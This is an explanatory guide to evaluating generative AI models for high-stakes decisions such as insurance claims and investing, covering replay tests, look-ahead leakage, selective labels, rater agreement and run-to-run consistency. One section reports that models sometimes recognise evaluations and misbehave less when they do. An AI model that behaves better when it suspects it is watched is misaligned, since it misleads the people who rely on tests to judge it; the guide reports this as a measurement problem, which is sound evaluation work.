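# Evaluating generative AI models for high-stakes decisions before they have a track record

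## What a track record shows and what can stand in for it

A generative AI model learns patterns from very large amounts of text and other data, then produces new text, code or images on request. The best known are large language models, which power chat assistants and may answer the same question differently if asked twice. One such model can draft a letter, summarise a medical file or recommend that an insurer pay a claim, so organisations can easily use it for decisions it was not specifically built to make. An organisation that does so may have no evidence of how well the model makes those decisions.

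The gap matters most for consequential decisions, those that change what a person or an organisation receives, owes or risks. Lawmakers have started to define such decisions more narrowly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, covers decisions about a consumer's access to, eligibility for or compensation in fields that include lending, employment, health care and insurance, and it expressly includes the adjudication of claims. The statute applies even if the model doesn't make the final decision, provided its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. The Colorado list doesn't cover investing a fund's capital, because that decision concerns no particular consumer, but it raises the same problem of evaluation.

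People usually trust a decision maker because of their track record. A model's track record consists of the decisions one version of it has made in one use, each matched with its later outcome. The outcome is whatever later shows whether the decision was right, such as an appeal, an audit, a relapse, or a return on investment. Without outcomes, even a million decisions don't show how well the model decides.

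The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US banking regulators, calls this comparison "outcomes analysis" and makes it one component of validation, which generally comes before a model's first use. Developers of a conventional credit model can do much of this analysis in advance on historical data. A footnote excludes generative models from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to work out its own controls.

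This example and its figures are invented. An insurer wants a generative model to either pay each disability benefit claim or refer it to a specialist. Only the specialist can refuse a claim. About a year after each decision, appeals by claimants and audits by the insurer's staff show whether it stood. The insurer must decide now whether to start using the model.

### Why the record is missing

The most obvious reason a model lacks a track record is that it is new, and a new version of an old model is new too. Colorado's legislators recognised this and required developers to tell their customers about any "material update", which they defined as any patch, release or revision, including a change to default settings, that the developer should know is likely to affect the system's outputs or performance in its intended use. If the disability insurer's vendor replaces the model every six months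 and outcomes take a year, the insurer will never have a complete record for the version it is running. It will have records of earlier versions, which are useful, but how useful depends on how similarly the versions decide.

A track record also doesn't carry over to a new use. A model with years of good decisions on dental claims has no track record on disability claims, where the files are longer and the medical questions are harder.

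Outcomes may also arrive too late to help someone who must choose between two models this month. Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) call this the "pre-realization" problem in *ValueBlindBench*. An investment model's reasons are available immediately, but the returns that would confirm or refute them may arrive months or years later. For example, an investment thesis can look wrong for two quarters and prove correct over five years.

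Delay affects some parts of a decision more than others. *From Checker to Forecaster* (2026) is about grading strategic plans whose results come late or never become public. It contrasts these plans with tasks where an evaluator can immediately inspect what a system retrieved, what it cited and what it had permission to see. The disability insurer could verify on the first day that the model opened the medical certificate and applied the current policy terms, but not that the claimant was unable to work.

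Even after the wait, outcomes appear for only some decisions. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, and the standard example is bail. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, a court that detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that defendant would have failed to appear, so its past decisions have removed outcomes that a risk-assessment tool is supposed to predict. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) finds the same pattern in child welfare, where some outcomes exist only for cases that staff chose to investigate. The missing cases are rarely a random subset, and the person who decided may have seen something that was never recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats such unrecorded information as central to comparing algorithms with human decision makers.

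Health insurance shows how large the gap in a track record can be. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests for advance approval of treatment under private plans within the US public insurance programme for older people. In 2024 insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests. Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

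The 80.7% reversal rate applies only to the 11.5% of denials that somebody thought worth appealing, so it does not show that four in five of all denials were wrong. If every reversal marks a wrong denial and every upheld denial was right, about 9% of all denials are known to be wrong (80.7% of 11.5%). The other 88.5% were never appealed, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere between 9% and 98%. The appeals figures also leave out the 48.7 million approvals, because a patient whose treatment goes ahead has no reason to appeal.

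A reversal on appeal does not prove that the original denial was wrong. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied. The appeals procedure also matters. In 2025, large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Only Medicare Advantage automatically sends upheld denials to an independent reviewer, and the US health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of this review could make insurers examine their own denials more carefully. Some of the difference between the markets may therefore come from the people who hear the appeals. A reversal is a proxy, meaning a recorded event that stands in for the fact of interest,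 which here is whether the original denial was wrong.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

Even a complete, prompt and accurate record of outcomes would partly reflect luck. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, argues that judging decisions by their outcomes measures the wrong thing, because the result of a choice typically depends on uncertainties the decision maker does not control. A good decision is one that makes sense given what the decision maker knew and what was at stake.

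The disability insurer can quantify the difference between a good decision and a good outcome. Suppose that wrongly paying a claim costs it $10,000, that referring a claim to a specialist costs $800 in time and delay, and, for simplicity, that the specialist is always right. Paying then has the lower expected cost whenever the chance that the claim is invalid is below 8%, since 8% of $10,000 is $800. If a claim's file suggests a 5% chance that it is invalid, paying is the right decision, at an expected cost of $500, even though auditors will later mark such a payment as an error one time in twenty. If the chance is 30%, the claim should go to the specialist. A model that pays it anyway has made a bad decision, even though auditors will record a success seven times in ten.

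Luck averages out over enough claims, which is why a long record is better evidence than a short one, but it does so more slowly than one might expect. If a model pays 1,000 claims, each with a 5% chance of being invalid, the expected number of bad payments is 50, but chance alone will commonly produce anything from about 37 to 63. Two equally good models could therefore look quite different. The averaging also depends on the cases being independent. One court ruling that narrows the legal definition of disability could turn hundreds of sound payments into apparent mistakes in the same week. Luck is an even bigger problem in investment. Chang and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, say that over periods shorter than several years, the signal in realised profits is roughly the same size as the noise, and they note that a short-term trade can make money by accident.

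Helzner therefore treats outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, for example that the decision maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the real probabilities. This is a good argument against judging individual decisions by their results, but a weaker one against track records. The insurer ultimately cares whether its money reached people who were entitled to it, and a model that keeps paying the wrong people over thousands of independent claims is making bad decisions. The argument does show that a record needs to be large, and that it should be compared with what a competent decision maker would have achieved on the same claims with the same information, rather than with zero errors.

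Expert opinion about which choice was correct is a flawed substitute for outcomes, though it might reduce the role of luck. Helzner considered using it in a study of insurance claims but found no existing answer key. Creating one would have required specialists to decide every case, which would have been expensive, and the answers would have depended on which specialists took part. Chang and colleagues decline to treat human experts as ground truth for investment decisions, arguing that experts have to wait for results just as the models do and may also reward good presentation.

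### Four substitutes for the record

An organisation that cannot wait for a track record can use four kinds of evidence. The first is past cases. In a replay test, the insurer runs the model on old claims whose outcomes it already knows. The second is consistency, which is tested by comparing the model's answers with one another, not with a correct answer. For example, the insurer can submit the same claim twice. The third is judged quality. Human experts or a judge (a language model prompted to score, rank or classify another model's outputs) grade each decision against written criteria called a rubric. The fourth is limited real use. The model decides live claims, at first with nobody acting on its decisions, and gains authority in stages as results come in.

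Each of these lacks something that a track record has. Replayed claims have real outcomes, but they come from a period that the model's training data may cover. Consistency can be measured without outcomes, and Helzner builds a graded measure of coherent choice on that basis, but a coherent model can still rely on false assumptions about disability. Judged quality is quick and cheap to measure, which makes it popular for release decisions. For instance, *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release procedure for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, and tests the procedure's judges on 1,200 labelled cases. The paper describes this as a test of the judges, not of the whole procedure. Limited real use comes closest to a track record, but it again requires a year's wait.

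### The basic measures

All four substitutes produce numbers, and the same few statistical ideas help in interpreting them. Reliability is how consistently a measurement repeats. A reliable judge gives the same output the same score each time. Validity is how well the score supports the claim it is used to make. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable, but its readings are not valid measures of weight. Similarly, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that high repeatability in language-model judges often conceals a severe position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Repeating the test with the answers in the same order does not reveal this bias.

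A 95% interval shows how far a result might be off because the evaluator saw only a sample. If the insurer audits 400 randomly chosen decisions and finds 40 wrong, its estimate of the error rate is 10%. The usual approximation for the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of cases. Here the margin is 2.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from 7.1% to 12.9%. The 95% means that if the insurer repeated the audit on many random samples, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The formula doesn't work when the auditors find no errors, but the true rate is then probably below 3/n, which is 1% for 300 cases.

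The confidence interval covers only sampling error. Treating the roughly 470,000 Medicare Advantage appeals as a random sample would give a margin of error of about a tenth of a percentage point around the 80.7% reversal rate, but that margin would not apply to the denials that nobody appealed.

Sensitivity and specificity describe the errors of a judge that accepts or rejects outputs. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable outputs that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unacceptable outputs that it rejects. (Some papers count the defect as the thing to detect, which swaps the two names.) Suppose experts consider 900 of 1,000 decisions by the insurer's model acceptable and the other 100 unacceptable. A judge that accepts 855 of the 900 and rejects 60 of the 100 has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. It passes 895 decisions in total, or 89.5%, which is very close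 to the true figure of 90%. The pass rate alone makes the judge look excellent because the 45 acceptable decisions it rejects nearly offset the 40 unacceptable ones it accepts.

Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Raw agreement flatters raters whenever most cases deserve the same answer. Suppose two raters each look at 100 decisions and each pass 90 of them:

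| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 85 | 5 |
| Rater A fails | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 cases out of 100. But two raters who passed 90% of cases at random, without reading them, would both pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1), and so would agree on 82%. Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was achievable beyond chance:

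κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

The figure is so low because, as the table shows, rater B failed only five of the ten decisions that rater A failed. Failures are what the insurer most needs to catch.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If each rater had passed half the decisions, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. A kappa measured on an evenly balanced test set can therefore look much better than one measured on ordinary claims, most of which are straightforward.

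For scores on a scale, such as one to five, evaluators often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Chang and colleagues use quadratic weights, which make the penalty grow with the square of the gap, so a four against a five has a penalty of 1 and a one against a five has a penalty of 16. Weighted or not, kappa measures only agreement, so two raters who share a misconception about disability law will score very well.

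## Replaying past cases

The disability insurer already has thousands of closed claims, many with known outcomes, that it can use for a replay test. Investors call this a backtest, and it is their standard way of assessing a trading rule.

### The procedure

A random sample of all claims from one period works best for the test, including claims that claimants later withdrew. An archive that keeps only tidy, completed claims creates the same survivorship bias as an investment backtest that covers only companies still trading today. Such a backtest leaves out the bankruptcies, so almost any strategy looks safer and more profitable than it was. Staff should also set some claims aside for a final test. If they keep rewriting the model's instructions until it does well on the same 500 claims, a high score on those claims partly reflects the number of attempts.

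Staff then remove everything the insurer learned after the decision. Appeal letters and audit notes are easy to spot, but it is harder to find a status field that reads "closed, paid", a diagnosis code that a clerk corrected months later, or a current copy of the policy in place of the one that applied at the time. If the model can search databases or the web, those sources also have to be limited to what was available on the decision date.

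Next, staff run the model on each file, using the version, instructions and tools they plan to use on real claims.

Finally, they compare the model's decisions with the outcomes. Suppose the model replays 1,000 old claims, pays 760 and refers 240 to a specialist. At the costs given earlier ($800 for a referral, $10,000 for a wrongful payment), referring all 1,000 claims would cost $800,000, while the model's 240 referrals cost $192,000. The $608,000 difference would cover 60 wrongful payments. So the insurer needs to know whether more than 60 of the 760 payments were wrongful, which would make the model more expensive than referring every claim.

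### Look-ahead leakage

Anyone can backtest a simple trading rule, such as "buy companies worth less than ten times last year's earnings", by applying it to the prices of 2016. Nothing that happened in 2017 will affect which companies the rule picks. But FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs*, a post from a company that sells AI forecasts, points out that nobody backtests human traders, because a trader cannot forget the Brexit vote and then say what they would have done before it.

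A language model's training data run up to a date called the training cutoff and may include the outcome of any case before that date. Look-ahead leakage occurs when a past case's outcome reaches the model through its training data or its inputs.

The clearest measurements come from trading agents, programs that use a language model to decide what to buy and sell. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five of them, all running on GPT-4o, which has a training cutoff of October 2023. They compared the agents' results in the middle two quarters of 2021 with those in the last two quarters of 2024. Every agent did much worse after the cutoff, with total returns falling by between 50% and 72% and Sharpe ratios (the return above a risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns) by between 51% and 62%. The market rose by almost the same amount in both periods (13.8% and 13.4%),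 so its overall performance does not explain the drop.

To test directly for memorisation, the same team asked GPT-4o and two other models 2,000 questions about market history from January 2022 to June 2023, such as what a share's closing price was on a given day. Average scores ranged from 85% to 93%, depending on the type of question. The team also altered the agents' inputs, for instance by removing an earnings report or replacing real prices with random ones, and found that 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. An agent that recalls the answer would be expected to produce this result, but so would an agent that always recommends buying.

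*Profit Mirage* overstates the decline when it says that returns after the cutoff collapse to "a statistical zero". A fall of 50% would turn a 40% return into a 20% return, still well above the market's 13%. In the paper's own results for July 2024 to June 2025, two existing agents, TradingAgents and HedgeAgents, earned more than a buy-and-hold investor on each of the six assets tested. One good year on six well-known assets does not prove skill. Comparing one pair of six-month periods also cannot show that memory caused the whole decline, since the agents may have suited the market of 2021 better for other reasons.

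The agents look worse in longer backtests. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a testing framework called FINSABER because published tests were so small. The original test of the agent FinMem covered five shares over six months, and the original test of TradingAgents covered three shares over three months. FINSABER covers 2004 to 2024, repeatedly selects new shares from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, and includes companies that later left the stock market.

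When FINSABER selected shares at random, 91 in total, buying and holding them earned 6.7% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.32. The agent FinAgent earned 4.5% with a ratio of 0.09, and another agent, FinMem, lost 0.1% with a ratio of −0.25. On shares that had recently risen, FinAgent earned more than buy-and-hold (14.0% a year against 9.9%), but its Sharpe ratio was lower (0.10 against 0.38). These returns and ratios are averages over many shares and periods, so a few very large gains may have raised FinAgent's average return. Neither agent earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market explained.

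Li, Kim and colleagues did not remove leakage, and GPT-4o had probably seen data from some of those two decades in training. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because leakage would have helped the agents, but they still lost. The argument is sound, but it only works for bad results, because when a model passes a test whose answers it may have seen, nobody can tell whether it passed by reasoning or by recall.

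Memory helped the agents a lot in *Profit Mirage* but little in FINSABER. A likely explanation is that models remember some companies far better than others. In the commentary *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, finance professor Sury makes this point about large companies, whose rises and falls journalists and analysts have explained many times.

By the same reasoning, a model is less likely to have been trained on the outcome of a private disability claim than on the price history of a famous share, because its developer is unlikely to have had the insurer's files. The exceptions are claims that reached a published court judgment and models that the vendor has trained further on the insurer's own archive. When Li, Zeng and colleagues further trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on market data from 2020 to 2022, its accuracy on the first half of 2022 rose from 52% to 72%, while its accuracy on data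 it had not seen fell by about a fifth. For most claims, though, the greater danger is that something in the file reveals the outcome.

### Remedies for leakage

The most reliable remedy is to use only cases from after the model's stated training cutoff. Sury describes a student project that "predicted" the 2023 rise of the chipmaker Nvidia almost perfectly but performed very poorly once the class moved the test period past the cutoff. This remedy can still fail if a developer later updates the model with newer data, although FutureSearch reports that it has never seen this happen in its own tests.

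Web search can undo the protection. FutureSearch warns against relying on a search engine's date filter, because publishers update old articles and the engine's choice of results can reflect later events. It instead saves 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for each question when the question is first asked, and lets the model search only those. An organisation that wants to run such tests next year therefore has to start saving material now.

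The other difficulty is that there are few recent cases. Voronina, Romanko and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI-enhanced Sector-based Investment Portfolio Construction*, asked twelve models to pick 20 shares in each sector of the S&P 500. The models' portfolios often beat their sector's index from January to March 2025, when markets were calm, but many fell behind from April to June, when markets were volatile. A test that stopped in March would have given a different result from one that started in April. One of the twelve, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a training cutoff of January 2025, so its training data overlapped with the first period.

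Recent cases are even scarcer for the disability insurer, because outcomes take a year. If the model's cutoff was nine months ago, no claim decided since then has an outcome yet. But the insurer can relax the rule a little for private claims, where the date that matters most is when the outcome became known. It can use claims decided between 12 and 21 months ago, because their outcomes arrived after the cutoff. The model's training data may still cover public events between the decision and the cutoff, such as a court ruling on the definition of disability, so staff should exclude claims those events affected.

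Testers can use older cases if they remove names and dates. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) describes a typical version, in which a program replaces every company name and ticker symbol with a numbered placeholder. The program keeps the summary of recent returns and price ranges so that the model has something to base its decision on. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) argues that such masking removes some cues that trigger recall but leaves subtler ones.

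Masking also removes information the model could legitimately use. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) gives the example of an announcement that would signal deeper trouble at a failing retailer but careful cost control at a profitable technology company. To measure the loss, the paper masks company transcripts from after the cutoff. The model cannot have memorised what followed, so any drop in predictive power probably comes from losing real information. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites evidence that this loss can be worse than the look-ahead bias masking is meant to prevent. Removing the claimant's occupation or the date of injury from a disability claim would reduce the risk of leakage but might make the claim impossible to decide.

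Telling the model to ignore later events is easier, but FutureSearch believes language models cannot suppress what they know. Testing the model's recall is more useful. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* does this by asking whether a company's shares rose or fell on a given date and reading the probabilities the model assigns to "up", "down" and "unknown". The model tends to answer "up" or "down" for years in its training data and "unknown" for later ones. The insurer could similarly give the model only a claim's identifying details, ask how the claim ended, and drop the claims where the model answers better than chance.

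A live test avoids look-ahead leakage because the outcomes do not exist when the model answers. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk ran one for Spain's securities regulator, described in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026). On the first trading day of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index. They tracked a portfolio of bets on the five highest-scoring companies and against the five lowest-scoring.

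| How the researchers asked | Average monthly return above the index | Correct predictions of which shares would beat the index |
|---|---|---|
| A plain question | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| A detailed scoring method | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| The same method, with a person correcting errors | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The return from plain questions was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other two returns look impressive, but they rest on ten monthly observations. The developers also updated their models during the test, so the results are not a track record in the strict sense, which requires a single version. The 3.04% return came from a person and a model working together, so it is weak evidence of how a model would perform alone.

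The live test revealed errors that a replay test with carefully prepared files would have missed. In one case, the researchers asked about Amadeus IT Group and a model looked up the accounts of a different company, Amadeus Fire AG. The insurer's equivalent of a live test is a shadow run, which again requires waiting a year for outcomes.

### Decisions nobody took

Selective labels also limit replay tests. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of lending. A new model might have approved an applicant the bank turned away, and the archive cannot show whether that applicant would have repaid the loan.

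The insurer replayed 1,000 claims, of which staff had paid 800 and refused 200. The model pays 700 of the 800, and audits show that 28 of those payments are wrong. It also pays 60 of the claims that staff refused. Claimants had appealed 10 of those 60 refusals, and reviewers overturned six and upheld four, which adds four wrongful payments. Nobody knows whether the other 50 claims were valid, so the model makes between 32 wrongful payments (if all 50 were valid) and 82 (if none were). The break-even point is 60, so the insurer still can't tell whether the model is cheaper than its specialists.

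Scoring only the payments with known outcomes can misrepresent the model's accuracy on all payments. Here it gives 32 errors in 710 payments, or 4.5%, well below the break-even rate of 8%. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls this approach naive and constructs an extreme case in which a model accepts only one type of applicant, all with the same outcome, so the data contain nothing about anyone else. The distortion also occurs in practice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research on lending algorithms which found that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent accuracy for applicants as a whole.

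Statisticians can replace the range with a single estimate if they make two assumptions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* sets out formally. The first is that, among claims with similar files, those staff refused were no more likely to be invalid than those they paid. The second is that every kind of claim had some chance of being paid and some chance of being refused. Both are doubtful here, because a specialist may have refused a claim over something they heard on the telephone and never wrote down, and staff may have refused some kinds of claim every time. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the file records everything that influenced the decision.

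The old decision can also change the outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* criticises prediction methods that treat decisions and outcomes as independent. If the insurer refuses a claim, the claimant may go back to work because they have no other income, and the file will then look as if they were fit to work all along.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a partial substitute for missing outcomes, which is to treat experts' decisions as the outcomes where the experts consistently agree. The insurer could ask several specialists to examine the 50 unresolved claims. If they agreed that 40 were valid, the count of wrongful payments would fall to between 32 and 42, below 60. This is worth a few days of the specialists' time, but the result would then depend on the specialists being right.

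### Human decisions as the answer key

Many replay tests count the model as correct whenever it agrees with what staff did. Agreement is easy to measure because every closed case has a decision, but this method counts every human mistake as a correct answer.

Suppose staff decided 100 claims and got 10 wrong. A perfect model would agree with them on only 90. A model that agrees on 95 must have repeated at least five of their mistakes, and its accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on where the five disagreements fall. An insurer that chose between these two models by their agreement with staff would reject the perfect one.

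Earlier studies of recruitment compared models with human ratings or past hiring, both of which may be biased. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues instead created pairs of résumés for which the right choice was known in advance. For each of 186 job descriptions, they used language models to separate the required qualifications from the preferred ones and to write a résumé that met exactly the requirements. They then made stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications, and weaker versions by removing the same number of required ones. In each pair, the stronger candidate had every relevant qualification of the weaker one and at least one more.

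Nine models compared the pairs and could decline to choose. When the candidates differed by one qualification, the models picked the stronger one in 44% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model and on which model had written the résumés. When they differed by three, the range was 73% to 99%. Eight of the nine models erred mostly by failing to choose, which a recruiter can catch. The ninth, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, picked the weaker candidate in about two-thirds of its errors.

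The researchers also made pairs of equally qualified candidates whose descriptions were worded differently and included names or awards that suggested a particular race or gender. The right response was to decline to choose, but most models picked a candidate in more than 10% of these pairs.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the test's design matters more than the scores. The design also has limits. When the team repeated the test with real, anonymised résumés, the models chose correctly nine percentage points less often on average. Castleman and colleagues describe a good result as necessary but not sufficient, because real candidates rarely differ so neatly. The insurer could build similar pairs by copying a valid claim and changing one decisive fact, such as dating the start of the illness after the policy expired. A model that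 approves both versions has a serious fault. Approving only the valid one is an easy test to pass, though, and insurers pay specialists mainly to judge claims with conflicting evidence.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a replay test because it recognises that it is being tested. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have reported in their published safety documents that their models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial or is probably an evaluation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has reported the same. In some of these tests, the models misbehaved less often when they showed this awareness, which suggests that good results can overstate how well a model behaves in ordinary use.

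Most of this evidence comes from scenarios that tempt a model to deceive someone or break a rule. It doesn't show how much recognizing a test affects a routine decision such as paying a claim, where the model has no obvious reason to act differently. Still, a replayed claim contains plenty of clues that it is a test, such as an old date, and some remedies for leakage add more, such as a placeholder for the employer's name or an instruction to ignore later events.

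The insurer can reduce the clues by keeping the instructions, file format and tools identical to those it will use on real claims. It can also compare the replay results with those from a later shadow run. If the model refers 24% of claims in the replay but only 15% of similar claims in the shadow run, the insurer should find out why before relying on the replay results.

### What a careful replay test establishes

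If the outcomes postdate the model's training cutoff and staff have rebuilt the files properly, a replay test shows how one version of the model would have decided a particular set of real claims and roughly what those decisions would have cost. The estimate applies to future claims only to the extent that they resemble the old ones.

Replay tests are especially useful for comparing two models, because both can decide the same claims. Suppose two models decide 500 claims with known outcomes and disagree on 40, with the first right on 28 of those and the second on 12. The 460 claims on which they agree don't show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each would be right on about 20 of the 40, and usually on between 14 and 26. The first model's 28 is therefore reasonable evidence that it is better on claims like these, provided the outcomes came after both models' training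 cutoffs.

A replay test can also rule a model out even when some outcomes are unknown. If audits and appeals had shown that 70 of the 760 payments were wrong, using the model would have cost more than sending every claim to a specialist, even if all the unresolved claims were valid.

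## Testing whether the model's decisions are consistent

The disability insurer may have few past claims whose outcomes became known after its model was trained. A consistency test doesn't require outcomes, so the insurer could run one on new claims the day they arrive.

The simplest consistency test is to submit the same claim twice. A more demanding test is to change the claim in a way whose correct effect is obvious. For example, rewording a sentence should have no effect. The most demanding test is to compare answers to logically related questions, such as the chance that a claim is valid and the chance that it is not.

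### Repeating the same case

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same claim should produce the same answer every time.

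In practice it often doesn't. Computers round numbers, and the rounding error in a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why this affects commercial models. A provider processes requests from many customers in batches, and a different batch size can change the order of the chip's additions. The insurer's claim can therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the provider is.

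Such a tiny change usually matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the variation negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Once one token changes, everything after it can change too, including the decision. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that switching from one common 16-bit number format to a more precise one made the probability of the leading token about 4 to 11 times more stable.

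Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, measured what an ordinary customer would see. The task was to read public documents about a blood glucose meter and label a regulatory requirement "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine". Suzuki sent 70 such requests to 14 commercial deployments (seven models, each reached through two services), five times a day on two days. Twelve of the 14 changed the label on at least one request. These are some of the results for the first day:

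| Model and service | Requests whose label changed (of 70) | Requests whose cited passages changed (of 70) | Chance that two runs give different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 3.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 8.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI API | 14 | 20 | 10.3% |

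In five answers to the same request, Claude Opus 5.5 said "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. The evidence it cited changed more often than the label, which matters to an insurer that has to explain its decisions to claimants.

Much of this variation may be ordinary random sampling, because eight of the 14 deployments rejected a temperature of zero and Google's four ignore the setting. But Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero, and its labels still changed. Suzuki also ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on a private server, using software that makes each result independent of the other requests in its batch. All 350 outputs were identical to those from requests sent one at a time. When the software was switched off, the text changed on 58 of the 70 requests and the label on five. Suzuki's company built the repeatable system that the paper recommends,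 and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced it.

The last column of the table is the disagreement rate, the share of cases on which two runs of the same model reach different decisions. With two runs per claim, the insurer just counts the claims that changed. With more runs, it takes the share of pairs that differ on each claim and averages over the claims. If the model pays a claim in a of n runs and refers it in the rest, that share is

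2a(n − a) / (n(n − 1)).

A claim that the model pays in four runs out of five scores 2 × 4 × 1 / 20, or 40%.

Some papers instead report the share of cases that changed at least once, which rises with the number of runs. If a model pays a certain claim 90% of the time, two runs have an 18% chance of differing, but ten runs have a 65% chance of including at least one change. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a medical triage system that used web search changed its answer on 13 of 50 scenarios (26%) over ten runs. This figure is not comparable with the 8.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 above.

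Getting the same answer from a few runs is weak evidence that a model is consistent. Suzuki calculates that if a model gives the same answer five times, the chance of a different answer on any one run could still be as high as 45% (0.55 to the fifth power is about 5%). It also helps to spread the runs over several days. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a label within a day, but it changed one or two between days under the same model name and version.

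How consistently a model repeats its answer depends heavily on the question. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), specialised models that only pick an option chose the same one in all three runs on 92% to 100% of 1,273 questions. Judges can be similarly consistent; *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that 96% to 100% of their repeated decisions matched. Graded opinions vary more. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations questions about responsibility in health care, ten times each, with answers on a five- or seven-point scale. Depending on the question, the median model gave its most common answer 63% to 84% of the time. If a model gives its most common answer 80% of the time, two runs will still differ about a third of the time.

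### What disagreement proves

Suppose the insurer runs 500 claims twice, and on 60 of them the model pays in one run and refers in the other, a disagreement rate of 12%. If every claim has one right answer, exactly one of the two decisions on each of those 60 claims is wrong. So even without knowing the right answer to any claim, the insurer can tell that at least 60 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong, an error rate of at least 6%.

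The general rule is that the error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. Let e be the chance that one run gets a particular claim wrong. Two independent runs disagree when one is right and the other is wrong, so the chance of disagreement is

d = 2e(1 − e).

Since 1 − e is at most 1, d is at most 2e, so e is at least d/2. This bound holds for each claim, so it also holds for the average over all claims.

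The 6% is only a minimum, because both runs could be wrong on any of the other 440 claims. The true error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 94%. Allowing for sampling error, the 95% interval for the disagreement rate runs from 9.2% to 14.8%, so a more cautious minimum for the error rate is 4.6%.

The assumption that there is one right answer is sometimes false. If a claim has an 8% chance of being invalid, which is the insurer's break-even point, neither decision is a mistake given only the file, and a model that alternates between them costs the insurer nothing extra. But the model still treats two people with identical files differently, and claimants and regulators may reasonably object to that.

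A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so zero disagreement between runs does not measure accuracy. In the medical multiple-choice test, a model called Luna Decisions gave the same answer in all three runs on every question it completed. It scored 89% each time, so it repeated its mistakes on about one question in nine. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports the same pattern with questions about legal contracts. In one result, the answers never changed on 24 of 30 questions, but three of those answers were wrong. In another, they never changed on 25 of 30, and four were wrong.

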